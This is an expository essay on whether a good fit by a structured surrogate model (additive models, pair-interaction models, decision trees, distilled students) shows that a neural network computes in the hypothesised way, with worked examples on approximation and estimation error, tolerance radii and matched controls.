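# Inferring a neural network's mechanism from how well structured surrogate models fit it

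## The inference from fit to mechanism

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers little by little until the function gives good outputs, without producing a description of the procedure the finished network follows. Researchers can read every number and still not know how the network gets its answers. A common way to find out is to guess how the network works, build that guess into the form of a second, simpler model, fit this model to the network, and check how well it predicts what the network does. If it predicts well, or better than models of other forms, researchers often conclude that the network computes in the way they guessed. The practice dates back to at least the mid-1990s, when Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, a program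 that queries a trained network and grows a decision tree (a branching series of simple tests) to imitate its answers.

A network's parameters are the numbers that are adjusted during training and fixed afterward. A layer is one step of the computation, which takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next layer. Activations are the numbers that pass through the layers for a given input, so they change with the input. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, an attention head computes a weighted average of vectors belonging to the tokens in the sequence, with weights that add up to one.

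The target network is the trained network whose mechanism we want to infer. Its mechanism consists of the intermediate quantities it computes and how each depends on the others. This is a computational version of what philosophers of science mean by "mechanism". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism as a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces some phenomenon.

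### Surrogates and structural constraints

A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to the target network. Li, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks*, trace the idea to engineering design, where an emulator replaces a more expensive physical system, and to cognitive science, where models of memory or attention explain behaviour whose causes nobody can observe directly. They fit surrogates to networks' predictions rather than to the correct answers because they want to learn about the networks.

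A structural constraint is a restriction on the surrogate's form that expresses a hypothesis about the mechanism. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes surrogate fitting as a choice from a class of permitted models, with one term that measures the mismatch with the target network and another that penalises unwanted structure, such as too many non-zero weights. A constraint can therefore either exclude a structure from the class or permit it but penalise it.

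Suppose the target network scores film reviews, with positive numbers for praise and negative ones for complaint. An investigator hides some of the words and records the score that remains. The hypothesis is that the network simply adds up a contribution from each word. An additive surrogate expresses it: a constant, plus a weight for every visible word. Its rival also has weights for pairs of words, so that two words together can count for more or less than their sum. Take a review whose verdict rests on the words "not bad", with invented scores:

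| Words visible | Target network | Best additive surrogate | Surrogate with a pair term |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | −0.875 | 0 |
| "not" | −0.5 | 0.375 | −0.5 |
| "bad" | −2 | −1.125 | −2 |
| both | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |

The usual measure of fit here is R², which is one minus the ratio of the surrogate's squared error to the squared variation in the network's scores. The additive surrogate reaches about 0.35 and its rival reaches 1. The rival's perfect score means very little, because its four coefficients can match any four numbers. A serious comparison therefore uses held-out data, meaning cases not used in the fitting.

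Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, compared an additive surrogate with one that includes interactions, using real models. They hid random subsets of the words in film reviews of 256 to 512 words and recorded a small language model's score for the remaining text. They did the same for question answering and for images with captions. The additive surrogate was a LASSO, a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero. Their own method fits an ensemble of decision trees and extracts the important interactions from it. On 1,000 held-out maskings of each input, the additive fit levelled off as the training data grew, while the fit with interactions kept improving and was roughly 15 to 25% better on average.

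### What the surrogate is fitted to

Outputs are the easiest data to collect. The investigator runs the target network on many inputs, records the answers, and fits the surrogate to them. Activations are a second kind of data, available only to someone with access to the network's internals. *Latent Debate* (Chen, Yin and Toni, 2025) distinguishes conventional surrogates, which approximate only the output, from structured ones, which also approximate the internal state that led to it.

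The remaining kind of data consists of the network's responses to interventions. An investigator can change the input, for example by deleting a sentence, or the internal state, for example by overwriting an activation halfway through the computation. Of the two, only changes to the internal state can distinguish mechanisms that compute the same function, because the network's outputs for all possible inputs already determine how it responds to any change in the input.

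Changing the input tests a surrogate more thoroughly than checking whether it agrees with the original model on unchanged inputs. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven language models in pairs on yes-or-no reading questions, treating one full model in each pair as a stand-in for the other, rather than using a simplified surrogate. The squared correlation between two models' confidence in the answer had a median of 0.72, compared with 0.45 for the shift in their confidence when a sentence was removed. Models that agreed on the answer often disagreed on which sentences mattered. Two competent models will agree on many answers merely because the answers are right, which explains some of this gap. When Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by their true answer, the gap narrowed, and among questions that both models got right, it reversed.

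### Fidelity and accuracy, function and mechanism

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate matches the target network, while accuracy is how closely a model matches the truth. On a heart-disease dataset, Craven and Shavlik's tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of test cases and classified 81.8% correctly, compared with 84.5% for the network. Fidelity is the relevant measure for inferring mechanism, and matching the network's mistakes counts as much as matching its correct answers.

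A surrogate can fit a network closely and still miss the behavior we most want to explain. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate accounted for 92% of the variance in the predictions but only 67% of the variance in the actual costs. A linear model fitted directly to the costs accounted for 78%, and the network for 87%. The network's advantage over a linear model was in the 8% of variance that the surrogate missed.

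The second distinction, between an input-output function and a mechanism, matters more. The function maps each input to an output, while the mechanism is how the network computes that output, and many mechanisms can compute the same function. For example, two networks could produce the scores in the table in different ways. In one, a unit responds only to the phrase "not bad" and adds 3.5 to the separate contributions of the two words. In the other, no unit responds specifically to the phrase, and "not" multiplies the sentiment of the next word by −0.75. The surrogate with a pair term fits both networks perfectly. Similarly, Craven and Shavlik acknowledged that their method, TREPAN, treats the network as a black box, so it would also extract a tree from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which works by looking up similar stored examples and has no tree inside it.

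Trained networks do differ in this way. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether the number of ones in a binary sequence is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest group of internal units that carried the running answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. They also report that a surrogate can predict measured responses almost perfectly and still be quite wrong about a property of the mechanism that is computed from it. In simulated systems with a few binary units, they fitted surrogates to responses to interventions and then computed integrated information, a measure of what a system loses when it is cut into parts. Near points where this quantity jumps, the value computed from 1% of the surrogates was off by more than 20%, although their predictions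 were almost perfect.

### Five premises

The step from a good fit to a claim about mechanism therefore needs more than the fit. Written out in full, it runs:

1. The structured surrogate predicts the target network better than its rivals on held-out data.
2. The gain reflects lower approximation error.
3. No incompatible structure fits as well.
4. The fit persists on new kinds of input.
5. The surrogate's parts correspond to parts of the network under intervention.

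Conclusion: the target network computes in the way the structural constraint describes.

In practice, arguments often go straight from something like premise 1 to the conclusion. *Latent Debate* comes close to this. Chen and colleagues treat the activations at each layer and token as arguments for or against a claim, combine them by a fixed rule, and find that the result agrees with one language model on up to 97% of its true-or-false decisions. They take their surrogate to be a faithful approximation of the model's thinking. It does use the model's real activations, which most surrogates don't. But a true-or-false answer is easy to match, and matching it doesn't show that the network weighs supporting and attacking signals by anything like that rule.

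Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, criticize the same step in neuroscience, where researchers infer from a correlation between a network and brain data that the network does what the brain does. This would be valid if correlating with the brain implied working the same way, but in their view nobody explicitly believes that about a system as complex as the brain. It is believable that a network that works like the brain will correlate with it, but inferring the mechanism from the correlation on that basis affirms the consequent. They regard a good fit as necessary but not sufficient. Their logic is right, but few scientists would say they were offering a deduction. A good fit can still raise the probability of a hypothesis, and it raises it more the harder the fit would have been to get if the hypothesis were false. Premises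 2 to 5 are best read as part of such a probabilistic argument, since each rules out a way of getting the fit without the mechanism.

Premise 2 concerns where a surrogate's error comes from. Let L(e) be the expected error of a surrogate e, let e* be the best surrogate of the permitted form, and let ê be the one that the investigator actually obtains from limited data. Then

L(ê) = L(e*) + [L(ê) − L(e*)].

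The first term is the approximation error, which more data does not reduce. The bracketed term is the estimation error, which comes from choosing parameters using a finite sample. Only the first term bears on whether the form is right, but a held-out test measures the sum, so with few samples a wrong form that is easy to estimate can score better than the right one. Butler and colleagues saw a version of this when SPEX, an earlier method that also allows interactions, became competitive with the additive surrogate only at the larger sample sizes.

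Premise 3 excludes even rivals that nobody tried. It specifies "incompatible" rivals because two surrogates may be the same account in different notation. The phrase detector and the multiplying "not" are different accounts, and the table doesn't distinguish them. Premise 4 may help. Suppose "awful" scores −3 by itself. If "not" multiplies, "not awful" should score −0.5 plus 2.25, or 1.75. If the network has only a detector for "not bad", "not awful" should score −0.5 plus −3, or −3.5.

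Premise 5 concerns the network's internal state. It starts from a high-level model and an alignment map. The high-level model is a small causal model or algorithm proposed as a description of what the network computes, and the alignment map matches parts of the network's internal state to that model's variables. The standard test is the interchange intervention, which runs the network on one input while setting part of its internal state to the value it takes on another. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. The theory of causal abstraction defines what success on them would mean.

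### Queries, explanations and discrepancy

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) supplies a common notation for all this. It also collects cases in which popular methods return plausible explanations of null networks, which are comparison networks that lack the mechanism in question, such as ones with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "significant" brain activity using a standard analysis that did not correct for the number of tests.

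The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a surrogate and to state three things about it. One is a distribution μ over queries, where a query is any well-defined question about the network, such as what it would output if a certain activation had a certain value. Another is the class E of admissible explanations. The last is a measure of discrepancy D between the network's answer to a query and the surrogate's. Together they define the risk of an explanation e:

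L(e) = the average, over queries q drawn from μ, of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

The residual risk is the lowest risk that any member of E can achieve, and is another name for the approximation error. Interchange intervention accuracy equals one minus the risk when μ is uniform over interchange interventions, the admissible explanations are the possible alignments, and D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one.

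For the review of the "not bad" film, let μ give equal weight to the four maskings and let D be the squared difference. The additive class then has a residual risk of about 0.77. If we exclude the case where both words are visible, the additive surrogate fits the other three cases exactly and its residual risk falls to zero, but it predicts −2.5 for the full phrase, which the network scores at +1. The network is the same in both cases, so a claim of good fit means little unless we know which queries it covers.

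The framework distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail. One is estimation error, which includes instability across random seeds, datasets and settings, as well as uncorrected multiple testing of the kind that found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon. Another is misspecification, where even the best admissible explanation fits badly. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove a case of misspecification in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*. If a simple one-layer transformer without information about word position receives the same token once, then twice, then three times, its output stays the same, because the attention weights add up to one and the head is averaging identical vectors. An additive model's output must change by the token's weight with each repetition. Apart from trivial exceptions, then, no such transformer computes an additive function of its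 tokens. The argument depends on comparing sequences of different lengths. If the investigator replaces hidden words with a blank token, the length stays fixed, and a head with equal weights could in principle compute an additive score by averaging. Here too, whether the problem arises depends on the choice of queries.

The five premises leave a gap because they don't require the surrogate to fit well. Premise 1 is comparative, and premise 2 requires only lower approximation error. An additive surrogate with an R² of 0.35 fits better than a rival with 0.20, but both are poor descriptions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the residual risk for this reason, and that recommendation is worth adding to premise 1.

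Premise 3 fails when a question is non-identifiable, which the framework treats as the deepest failure. A question is identifiable when the available evidence can single out one answer, up to differences that the investigator has declared irrelevant. If it is not identifiable, more data of the same kind will not help. Without the "both visible" case, the pair term in the film example could take any value and the fit would still be perfect. Explanations in terms of components have the same problem when a network has two pathways, either of which suffices. The investigator can either narrow the class of explanations or run more discriminating tests on the network. Linear systems with different weights and even different sizes can compute the same function, but the smallest one that does so is unique up to a change of coordinates, as *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026)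 recounts. No such exact result exists for transformers.

The fourth failure is to measure one thing and claim another. In the standard example, an investigator finds that a linear formula can recover a concept from the activations and reports that the network computes with that concept. Premise 5 at least partly guards against this. Butler and colleagues are careful to present their method as a way to find which combinations of inputs matter, and they leave how the model computes with those inputs to further work.

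### What an explanation is for

The conclusion of the five premises is that the network computes in a certain way, but people disagree about what that means. Realists think there is a fact about how the network computes, which the surrogate can get right or wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network that generalises contains a unique explanation of its own behaviour, in the form of computations over its learned representations. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished the goal of a computation from its algorithm and its physical implementation. In his terms, the realist wants to find the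 algorithm, while the implementation can already be inspected in full.

Pragmatists judge an explanation by what one can do with it. Williams and colleagues object to the assumption that there is one true way to divide a network into parts, and point to biology, where ecosystems, organs and molecules all support genuine mechanistic explanations. Their machine learning example is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into candidate features whose number depends on the experimenter's settings. A realist will see this dependence as an unsolved problem, but a pluralist may not, because coarse and fine divisions serve different purposes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sides with the pragmatists but denies that this makes explanation a matter of taste, because which surrogate is best is an objective question once someone has fixed the queries, the class of surrogates and the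 discrepancy.

The dispute affects how many of the premises one needs. Someone who only wants to predict the network's outputs on familiar inputs needs just the first. Someone who wants to edit the network, or to predict its outputs on unfamiliar inputs, needs the rest too, whether they are a realist or a pragmatist. Realists and pragmatists disagree about premise 3. When two incompatible surrogates fit equally well, a realist says that at least one of them is false and the evidence is incomplete, while a pragmatist may keep both as long as they work for the queries at hand. But the phrase detector and the multiplying "not" stop being equally useful once the inputs include "not awful", because they predict different outputs for it.

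## How a wrong structure can predict better on few samples

Premise 2 requires the structured surrogate to fit better because its approximation error is lower, not just because it has fewer parameters to estimate. A false structure can predict better than the true one when data are scarce enough, and how scarce depends on the noise and on how much the false structure leaves out.

### The parts of prediction error

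Suppose the target network is a language model that draws its words at random, so that its score on the same input varies from run to run. A surrogate's expected squared error on held-out scores then has three parts:

held-out error = noise + approximation error + estimation error.

The noise is the variance of the scores around their average for a given input, and no surrogate can predict it. The other two parts are defined as before, but measured against that average. As *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains, a larger class of models has a lower approximation error but a higher estimation error, so a class of moderate size tends to predict best. The best size depends on how much data there is.

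That overview treats approximation error and estimation error as other names for bias and variance. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019), however, argues that the two pairs are similar but not identical. The difference matters for surrogates fitted with a penalty. A penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero adds bias but does not change the approximation error, because the class of permitted surrogates stays the same.

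Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, distinguishes modelling to test a theory, which tries to minimise bias, from modelling to forecast, which minimises the sum of squared bias and variance and may accept a wrong form to do so. A researcher who infers a network's mechanism from held-out error is using the forecasting criterion to test a theory about the network.

### When leaving out a real term helps

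Suppose a network's score is x₁ + x₂ + 0.2·x₁·x₂ plus noise with variance 1. Each input is +1 or −1, depending, for example, on whether a word is visible or hidden. The investigator uses a balanced design, in which the four input combinations occur equally often. The additive surrogate has one coefficient for x₁ and one for x₂. A second surrogate also has a coefficient for the product x₁·x₂, which gives it the correct form. Neither has a constant term.

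In a balanced design the three columns of data are uncorrelated, so the estimate of each coefficient has variance 1/n, where n is the number of scores. Because the inputs are ±1, each estimated coefficient adds 1/n to the expected squared error at every input. The additive surrogate also omits the term 0.2·x₁·x₂, whose square is always 0.04. Its expected squared error beyond the noise is therefore 0.04 + 2/n, compared with 3/n for the surrogate that includes the term.

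| n | Additive surrogate | Surrogate with the interaction | Samples in which the interaction surrogate is more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.375 | 43% |
| 16 | 0.165 | 0.1875 | 58% |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 95% |
| 400 | 0.045 | 0.0075 | almost all |

The false structure has a lower average error than the true one at n = 16 and a higher one at n = 100, and the two error curves cross at n = 25. The last column, which assumes normally distributed noise, shows that a single comparison is unreliable. At n = 16 the true form is more accurate in most samples, but the gap is larger in the samples where it is less accurate. The held-out errors also include the noise, which makes them 1.165 and 1.1875, a difference of about 2%.

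Wu, Harris and McAuley (2007), in *The Use of Simplified or Misspecified Models*, studied this effect for linear regression in general. In the form that Shmueli gives, a regression that leaves out q real terms predicts better when

qσ² > β₂′X₂′(I − H₁)X₂β₂.

Here σ² is the noise variance, and β₂ lists the true coefficients of the omitted terms. X₂ holds the omitted terms' values, with a row for each observation and a column for each term, so X₂β₂ is what these terms contribute to each score. The matrix H₁ turns any list of n numbers into the closest list that the retained terms can produce. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged, so I − H₁ extracts the part of a list that the retained terms cannot produce. The prime marks a transpose, and multiplying by the transpose here squares each entry of that part and sums the squares over the observations.

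The left side, qσ², is the amount that estimating q more coefficients adds to the total squared error over the n sampled inputs. The right side is the squared error that including the extra terms removes. In the example, q and σ² are both 1, the omitted coefficient is 0.2, and the retained terms cannot approximate any part of the product, so the condition becomes 1 > 0.04n, or n < 25.

Shmueli lists the situations that favour the smaller model: very noisy data, small omitted coefficients, highly correlated predictors, and a small sample or a narrow range of values for the omitted terms. Investigators of networks can create the correlations themselves by deleting whole sentences rather than single words. The words of a sentence then always disappear together, so the term for one word can stand in for the term for another.

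The condition also shows that omitting strong structure is unlikely to improve prediction. The additive surrogate for the "not bad" review had an approximation error of about 0.77, so with noise of variance 1, including the pair term would improve prediction at any sample size large enough to fit both surrogates. Omitting structure that is real but weak can improve prediction on few samples, and a trained network may have a great deal of such structure.

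The smaller model can still be a good choice for prediction. *The bias bias* (2015) argues that forecasters in marketing and finance overrate bias and neglect variance, and that they can do better by ignoring some attributes or the dependencies between attributes. An additive surrogate ignores those dependencies. But if ignoring dependencies improves forecasts even when they exist, a better forecast is weak evidence that they don't. Shmueli quotes Hagerty and Srinivasan's 1991 conclusion that a less true but more parsimonious model can have higher predictive validity.

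### The tolerance radius

How wrong can a simple form be before the richer one overtakes it? Hjort (2026), in *Estimation in moderately misspecified models*, gives a general answer, which he worked out in the 1990s. He compares a narrow model with a wide one that has a single additional parameter γ. The narrow model fixes γ at some value γ₀, usually the value at which the extra term vanishes. In large samples, estimates from the narrow model have the lower mean squared error, or tie, if and only if

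|γ − γ₀| ≤ κ/√n.

The wide model estimates γ with a standard error of about κ/√n. Leaving a term out therefore gives better estimates when the term's true size is smaller than its standard error. Hjort calls this threshold the tolerance radius. With one extra parameter, the radius is the same for every smooth quantity estimated from the model, except those that both models estimate equally well. In the worked example κ is 1, so the radius is 1/√n, or 0.2 when n is 25.

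Significance tests usually fail to detect the missing term inside the radius. At the edge, a test at the usual 5% level detects it only 17% of the time. Akaike's information criterion, a standard score that rewards fit and penalizes each parameter, does not help much either. Hjort calculates that it selects the narrow model 84% of the time when that model is exactly true and 65% of the time at the edge of the radius. Its choice of the narrow model is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely when that model is true as when the error is that large, which is very little evidence that the model is true.

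Keeping the narrow model for its accuracy can make confidence intervals unreliable. Hjort shows that intervals computed from a wrong narrow model cover the true value less often than they should, unless the model's error doesn't affect the quantity being estimated. In the worked example, a nominal 90% interval for the network's average score on a given input contains that average about 82% of the time at n = 25. Coverage falls to about 59% at n = 100 because the interval shrinks while the bias stays the same.

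### What replaces noise in a deterministic network

Investigators usually fit surrogates to quantities that don't vary between runs, such as the score a network assigns before any random draw, so the noise is zero. If the true function also belongs to the surrogate's class, the estimation error disappears once the queries determine every coefficient. In practice, either condition can fail.

A surrogate with the right structure can predict worse when there are too few queries to determine its coefficients. For a review of 256 words, an additive surrogate has 257 coefficients, counting a constant, whereas a surrogate with every pair of words has 32,897. With 5,000 maskings, infinitely many choices of coefficients for the pair surrogate fit the data perfectly. The fitting method needs a rule for selecting among them, typically one that favors small coefficients or few nonzero ones. If the pair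 surrogate then performs poorly on held-out maskings, the rule may have been unsuitable, even though the network does combine words in pairs. For example, SPEX, the earlier interaction method, needed larger samples to compete with an additive fit.

The network may also compute something that neither class can express. *Benign Overfitting and Noisy Features* (2020) shows that when the target lies outside the model class, a separate misspecification term joins bias and variance in the error. The part of the target outside the class also affects estimation. Suppose the network computes x₁ + x₂ + 0.2·x₁·x₂ + x₃·x₄·x₅ with no randomness, and the investigator fits the same two surrogates as before, which use only x₁ and x₂. If the investigator draws all five inputs at random, the last product is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of x₁ and x₂, so for the surrogates it is noise of variance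 1. The additive surrogate again predicts better on average until n is around 25.

Unlike real noise, this pseudo-noise doesn't average out when the same query is repeated, but a well-chosen set of queries can remove it completely. If the investigator runs all 32 combinations of the five inputs, the leftover product cancels out of every estimate, and the surrogate with the interaction recovers 0.2 exactly. Running every combination isn't feasible for a text of 256 words, but a partly balanced set of queries can still work better than a random one.

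Testing whether a structure holds exactly also takes few queries when the network is deterministic. With the other inputs held fixed, we can add the scores for the two cases where x₁ and x₂ are equal and subtract the scores for the two cases where they differ. The result is zero for any additive function. Here it is 0.8, so four queries are enough to show that the network is not additive. Few trained networks would pass such a test for any simple structure, so it is usually more interesting to ask how large the approximation error is.

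### Separating the two errors

The most direct remedy is to plot a learning curve, which shows each surrogate's held-out error as it is fitted to more queries. Estimation error shrinks with more queries but approximation error remains, so the error of a surrogate with the wrong form levels off above that of one with the right form. For surrogates like those in the example, error plotted against 1/n is close to a straight line, and extending the line to 1/n = 0 estimates the error with unlimited data. The additive fits of Butler and colleagues levelled off while the fits with interactions went on improving, as one would expect if language models combine words. Queries to a network are usually easier to collect than observations of people or animals, so there is seldom a good reason to report only one sample size.

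A learning curve may have to extend to large samples before the wrong structure starts to predict worse. Shalizi (2024), in *Testing Parametric Regression Specifications with Nonparametric Regression*, simulated data from a slightly wavy curve, 0.2 + ½(1 + sin(x)/10)x for x between 0 and 3, with noise of standard deviation 0.15. He compared a straight line with a kernel smoother, which predicts each point from a weighted average of nearby data and can follow almost any smooth curve. The straight line is wrong, but it predicted slightly better until shortly before n = 500. An investigator who stopped at 200 observations would have seen it predict better at nearly every sample size. Some rival structures fit equally well even with unlimited data, so no learning curve can distinguish them.

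#### Controls with the same number of parameters

Another remedy is to use a control that has the wrong structure but the same number of parameters as the right one. In the worked example, the control could replace the product x₁·x₂ with x₁·x₃, where x₃ is another balanced input that does not affect the score. The control's excess error is then 0.04 + 3/n, and the correct surrogate's is 3/n. The estimation errors cancel, so the expected gap is 0.04 at every sample size. At n = 16, the correct surrogate therefore predicts better than this control on average, even though it predicts worse than the smaller additive surrogate.

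An investigator would need many such controls for a hypothesis with more structure. If the hypothesis is that a network combines words along the branches of a grammatical tree, suitable controls are random trees over the same words with the same number of branches. The hypothesised tree should predict better than nearly all of them. If it predicts better only than an additive model, the improvement may come from using any tree, not this particular one.

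Surrogates with the same number of parameters can differ in flexibility. If the fitting procedure selects ten word pairs from the 32,640 in a 256-word review, the surrogate has only ten pair coefficients, but it can fit far more patterns than one whose ten pairs were fixed in advance. The control must therefore be fitted with an equally broad search.

#### Equal regularisation

Regularisation, which restrains a model's parameters, for example by penalising large coefficients, can reverse a comparison between structures. At n = 16 the additive surrogate had an excess error of 0.165, and its rival, which has the true structure, had 0.1875. Multiplying the rival's estimate of the interaction by 0.39, the best possible factor here, lowers its excess error to about 0.149, below the additive surrogate's. The investigator couldn't know this factor in advance, but could use the data to get part of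 the benefit. Hjort recommends mixing the narrow and wide estimates, with more weight on the wide model the larger γ looks relative to its standard error. Applied to the worked example, his figures imply that the mixture does better than either estimate alone between about 18 and 52 observations.

If one surrogate gets a carefully tuned penalty and its rival gets a default setting, the result reflects the tuning as much as the structures. Using the same numerical penalty on both isn't necessarily fair either, because the same number can restrict parameters on different scales to different degrees. A reasonable minimum is to tune every surrogate by the same procedure, on the same data, with the same amount of searching. In a large simulation reported in *Prediction Can Be Safely Used as a Proxy for Explanation*, Scholz and Bürkner (2022) instead gave all parameters flat priors, which favour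 no value over another, because they saw no way to specify equivalent priors for models of different types.

#### A calibrated test against a flexible smoother

A flexible model will usually fit the data in hand better than a restricted one, even when the restriction is true. Shalizi describes a way to find out how much better it should fit:

1. Fit the restricted model and a flexible smoother to the data, and record how much lower the smoother's mean squared error is.
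2. Simulate new data from the fitted restricted model, as if it were the truth.
3. Fit both models to the simulated data and record the difference again.
4. Repeat the simulation many times, and see how often the simulated difference exceeds the real one.

In his first example, the truth is log(1 + x) plus noise, with 300 observations. A straight line accounts for 81% of the variance, which many people would take as a success. The line's mean squared error is 0.0311, compared with 0.0240 for the smoother. None of 200 simulations from the straight line produced so large a gap between the two errors, so the test rejects the line with a p-value of about 0.005. In his second example, the truth is a straight line. The gap is 0.0013 and the p-value is 0.14, which gives no reason to reject the line.

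Shalizi points out that a high p-value may mean either that the restricted form is nearly right or that there are too few data. A fully flexible smoother needs a great deal of data when there are many inputs, so he suggests an additive model as a compromise, but this does not help when additivity is the hypothesis being tested. His simulations also add independent random noise to each point, whereas the residuals from a surrogate of a deterministic network are the part of the network's function that the surrogate fails to capture. Similar inputs may therefore have similar residuals. If they do, the simulations need to reproduce this pattern, or the p-value will be wrong.

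### When the right structure fits badly

A true structure may fit poorly because the fitting procedure never found the right parameters. The surrogate's error then also includes optimisation error, the gap between the surrogate the procedure ends with and the best fit to the same data. Ordinary least squares has practically none, since it finds the best coefficients directly. Trees grown split by split, and surrogates that are themselves neural networks, can have a lot.

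The clearest evidence comes from knowledge distillation, where engineers train a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) gave the student the same architecture as the teacher. The approximation error was therefore zero, because a student with the teacher's parameters would match it perfectly. On an easy task, where the teacher was a small network that had learned to read digits from 200 examples, a student trained on enough images agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test cases. With ResNet-56, a larger network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80% even after Stanton and colleagues added 50,000 synthetic images.

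They considered two explanations. The first was estimation error, meaning that the student had seen too few of the teacher's answers, or the wrong ones. More varied images helped only slightly. The second was that training had failed to match the student to the teacher even on the training images. They tested this with a smaller network, ResNet-20, again with an identical student. The student agreed with the teacher on 78.95% of the training images after 300 passes through the training data, and on only 83.3% after 5,000 passes. A different optimiser did worse.

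They then started the student from a blend of random parameters and the teacher's final ones. With a quarter or less of the teacher in the blend, training settled on a poor solution. At 37.5%, the student's agreement with the teacher suddenly rose to nearly 100%. A good solution therefore existed, but training from a random start did not reach it. Starting the student from the teacher's *initial* parameters did not change the agreement.

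The advice to collect more queries has a drawback, because more queries reduce the estimation error but make the optimisation harder. Stanton and colleagues found that as the set of training images grew, agreement rose on test images but fell on the training images. A learning curve may therefore level off because of poor optimisation and look just like a curve with high approximation error.

The same experiments show that a high raw agreement rate can be weak evidence that a student has copied its teacher. Stanton and colleagues also trained students on a separate, independently trained teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as its own students did, because all of them classified many of the same images correctly. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) centred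 a study of more than 4,000 models on such controls. In their main experiments, they gave the student the teacher's architecture and initial parameters, then compared it with a network trained without the teacher and one trained towards a "teacher" that rated every class as equally likely. The real teacher's students were often only marginally more similar to it than the controls were. Where the extra similarity was substantial, it was often concentrated on the teacher's mistakes.

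Other results also suggest that a student's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it agrees with its teacher, and that agreement is a poor guide to whether the student has the right form. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (Yaşar, 2026) found roughly the same agreement across four pairs of image networks of different sizes, although the students' gains in accuracy differed. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance.

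Distillation research also suggests that an investigator with few queries should record the network's full scores, not just its decisions. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, trained students on small fractions of a dataset, using either the correct labels or the teacher's full set of probabilities. With 10% of a 100-class image dataset, students trained on labels reached 35% accuracy, and those trained on the teacher's probabilities scored about 25 percentage points higher. With the whole dataset, the advantage was about 2 points. Blurring the labels evenly across classes added less than one point at any size, so the benefit came from the information in the teacher's probabilities. The study measured accuracy, however, not fidelity to the teacher.

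When a structured surrogate fits a network badly, an investigator can check for optimisation failure by following Stanton and colleagues' design. The investigator gives known parameters to a surrogate of the hypothesised form, uses it to answer the same queries, and then fits a fresh surrogate of the same form to those answers. If this fit is also poor, the poor fit to the network is no evidence against the structure. A good fit is less conclusive, since the parameters that would match the network may be harder to find than the ones the investigator chose.

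### Prediction as a sign of approximate truth

Many scientists would reply that prediction is still the best evidence available. Their argument, which Scholz and Bürkner trace to Breiman and to Yarkoni and Westfall, is that a model that predicts badly is more likely to have missed or misrepresented an important feature of the process, so we should be wary of its explanations. On this view, a surrogate that predicts a network well must have got something right.

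Scholz and Bürkner tested when this holds. They simulated 28,800 datasets of 100 observations each, in which a cause x had a known effect, sometimes zero, on an outcome y, and four other variables were related to x or y in different ways. They fitted 60 regression models to each dataset, using five sets of variables. Three sets allow an unbiased estimate of the effect. The other two do not, because they leave out a common cause of x and y or include a common consequence of them. Within each set, the models differed in their assumptions about the distribution of y and the curve relating it to the predictors.

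With an unbiased set of variables, the models that predicted better also tended to estimate the effect better. For outcomes with only a lower bound, this happened in 95% to 99% of datasets, depending on the scenario, compared with 59% to 79% with a biased set. For outcomes bounded on both sides, the ranges were 63% to 94% with an unbiased set and 51% to 93% with a biased one, so the contrast was less clear. More worryingly, with a biased set, either the better-predicting models produced false positives more often than the worse ones, or all the models produced them nearly every time.

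According to the title of Scholz and Bürkner's study, prediction can safely stand in for explanation, but only among models that share a correct causal structure. They compared models with the same variables and left comparisons between different causal structures to later work. They note that including a common consequence of x and y is already known to improve prediction while distorting the estimate of x's effect on y. Comparing an additive surrogate with a tree is a choice between structures, so these simulations give much less support for using prediction to find a surrogate's structure than for using it to settle the details once the structure is known.

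A more limited version of the defence survives, and Hjort's radius shows how strong it is. If a surrogate without an interaction has the lower expected error at sample size n, the missing coefficient is no larger than about κ/√n. In the worked example, this limit is 0.25 when n is 16, which is a quarter of the size of each main effect and not negligible. At n = 10,000 it is 0.01. So if a simple surrogate still predicts better after many queries than a rival that contained the term and was tuned and optimised equally well, the simple surrogate is approximately right about the network's function.

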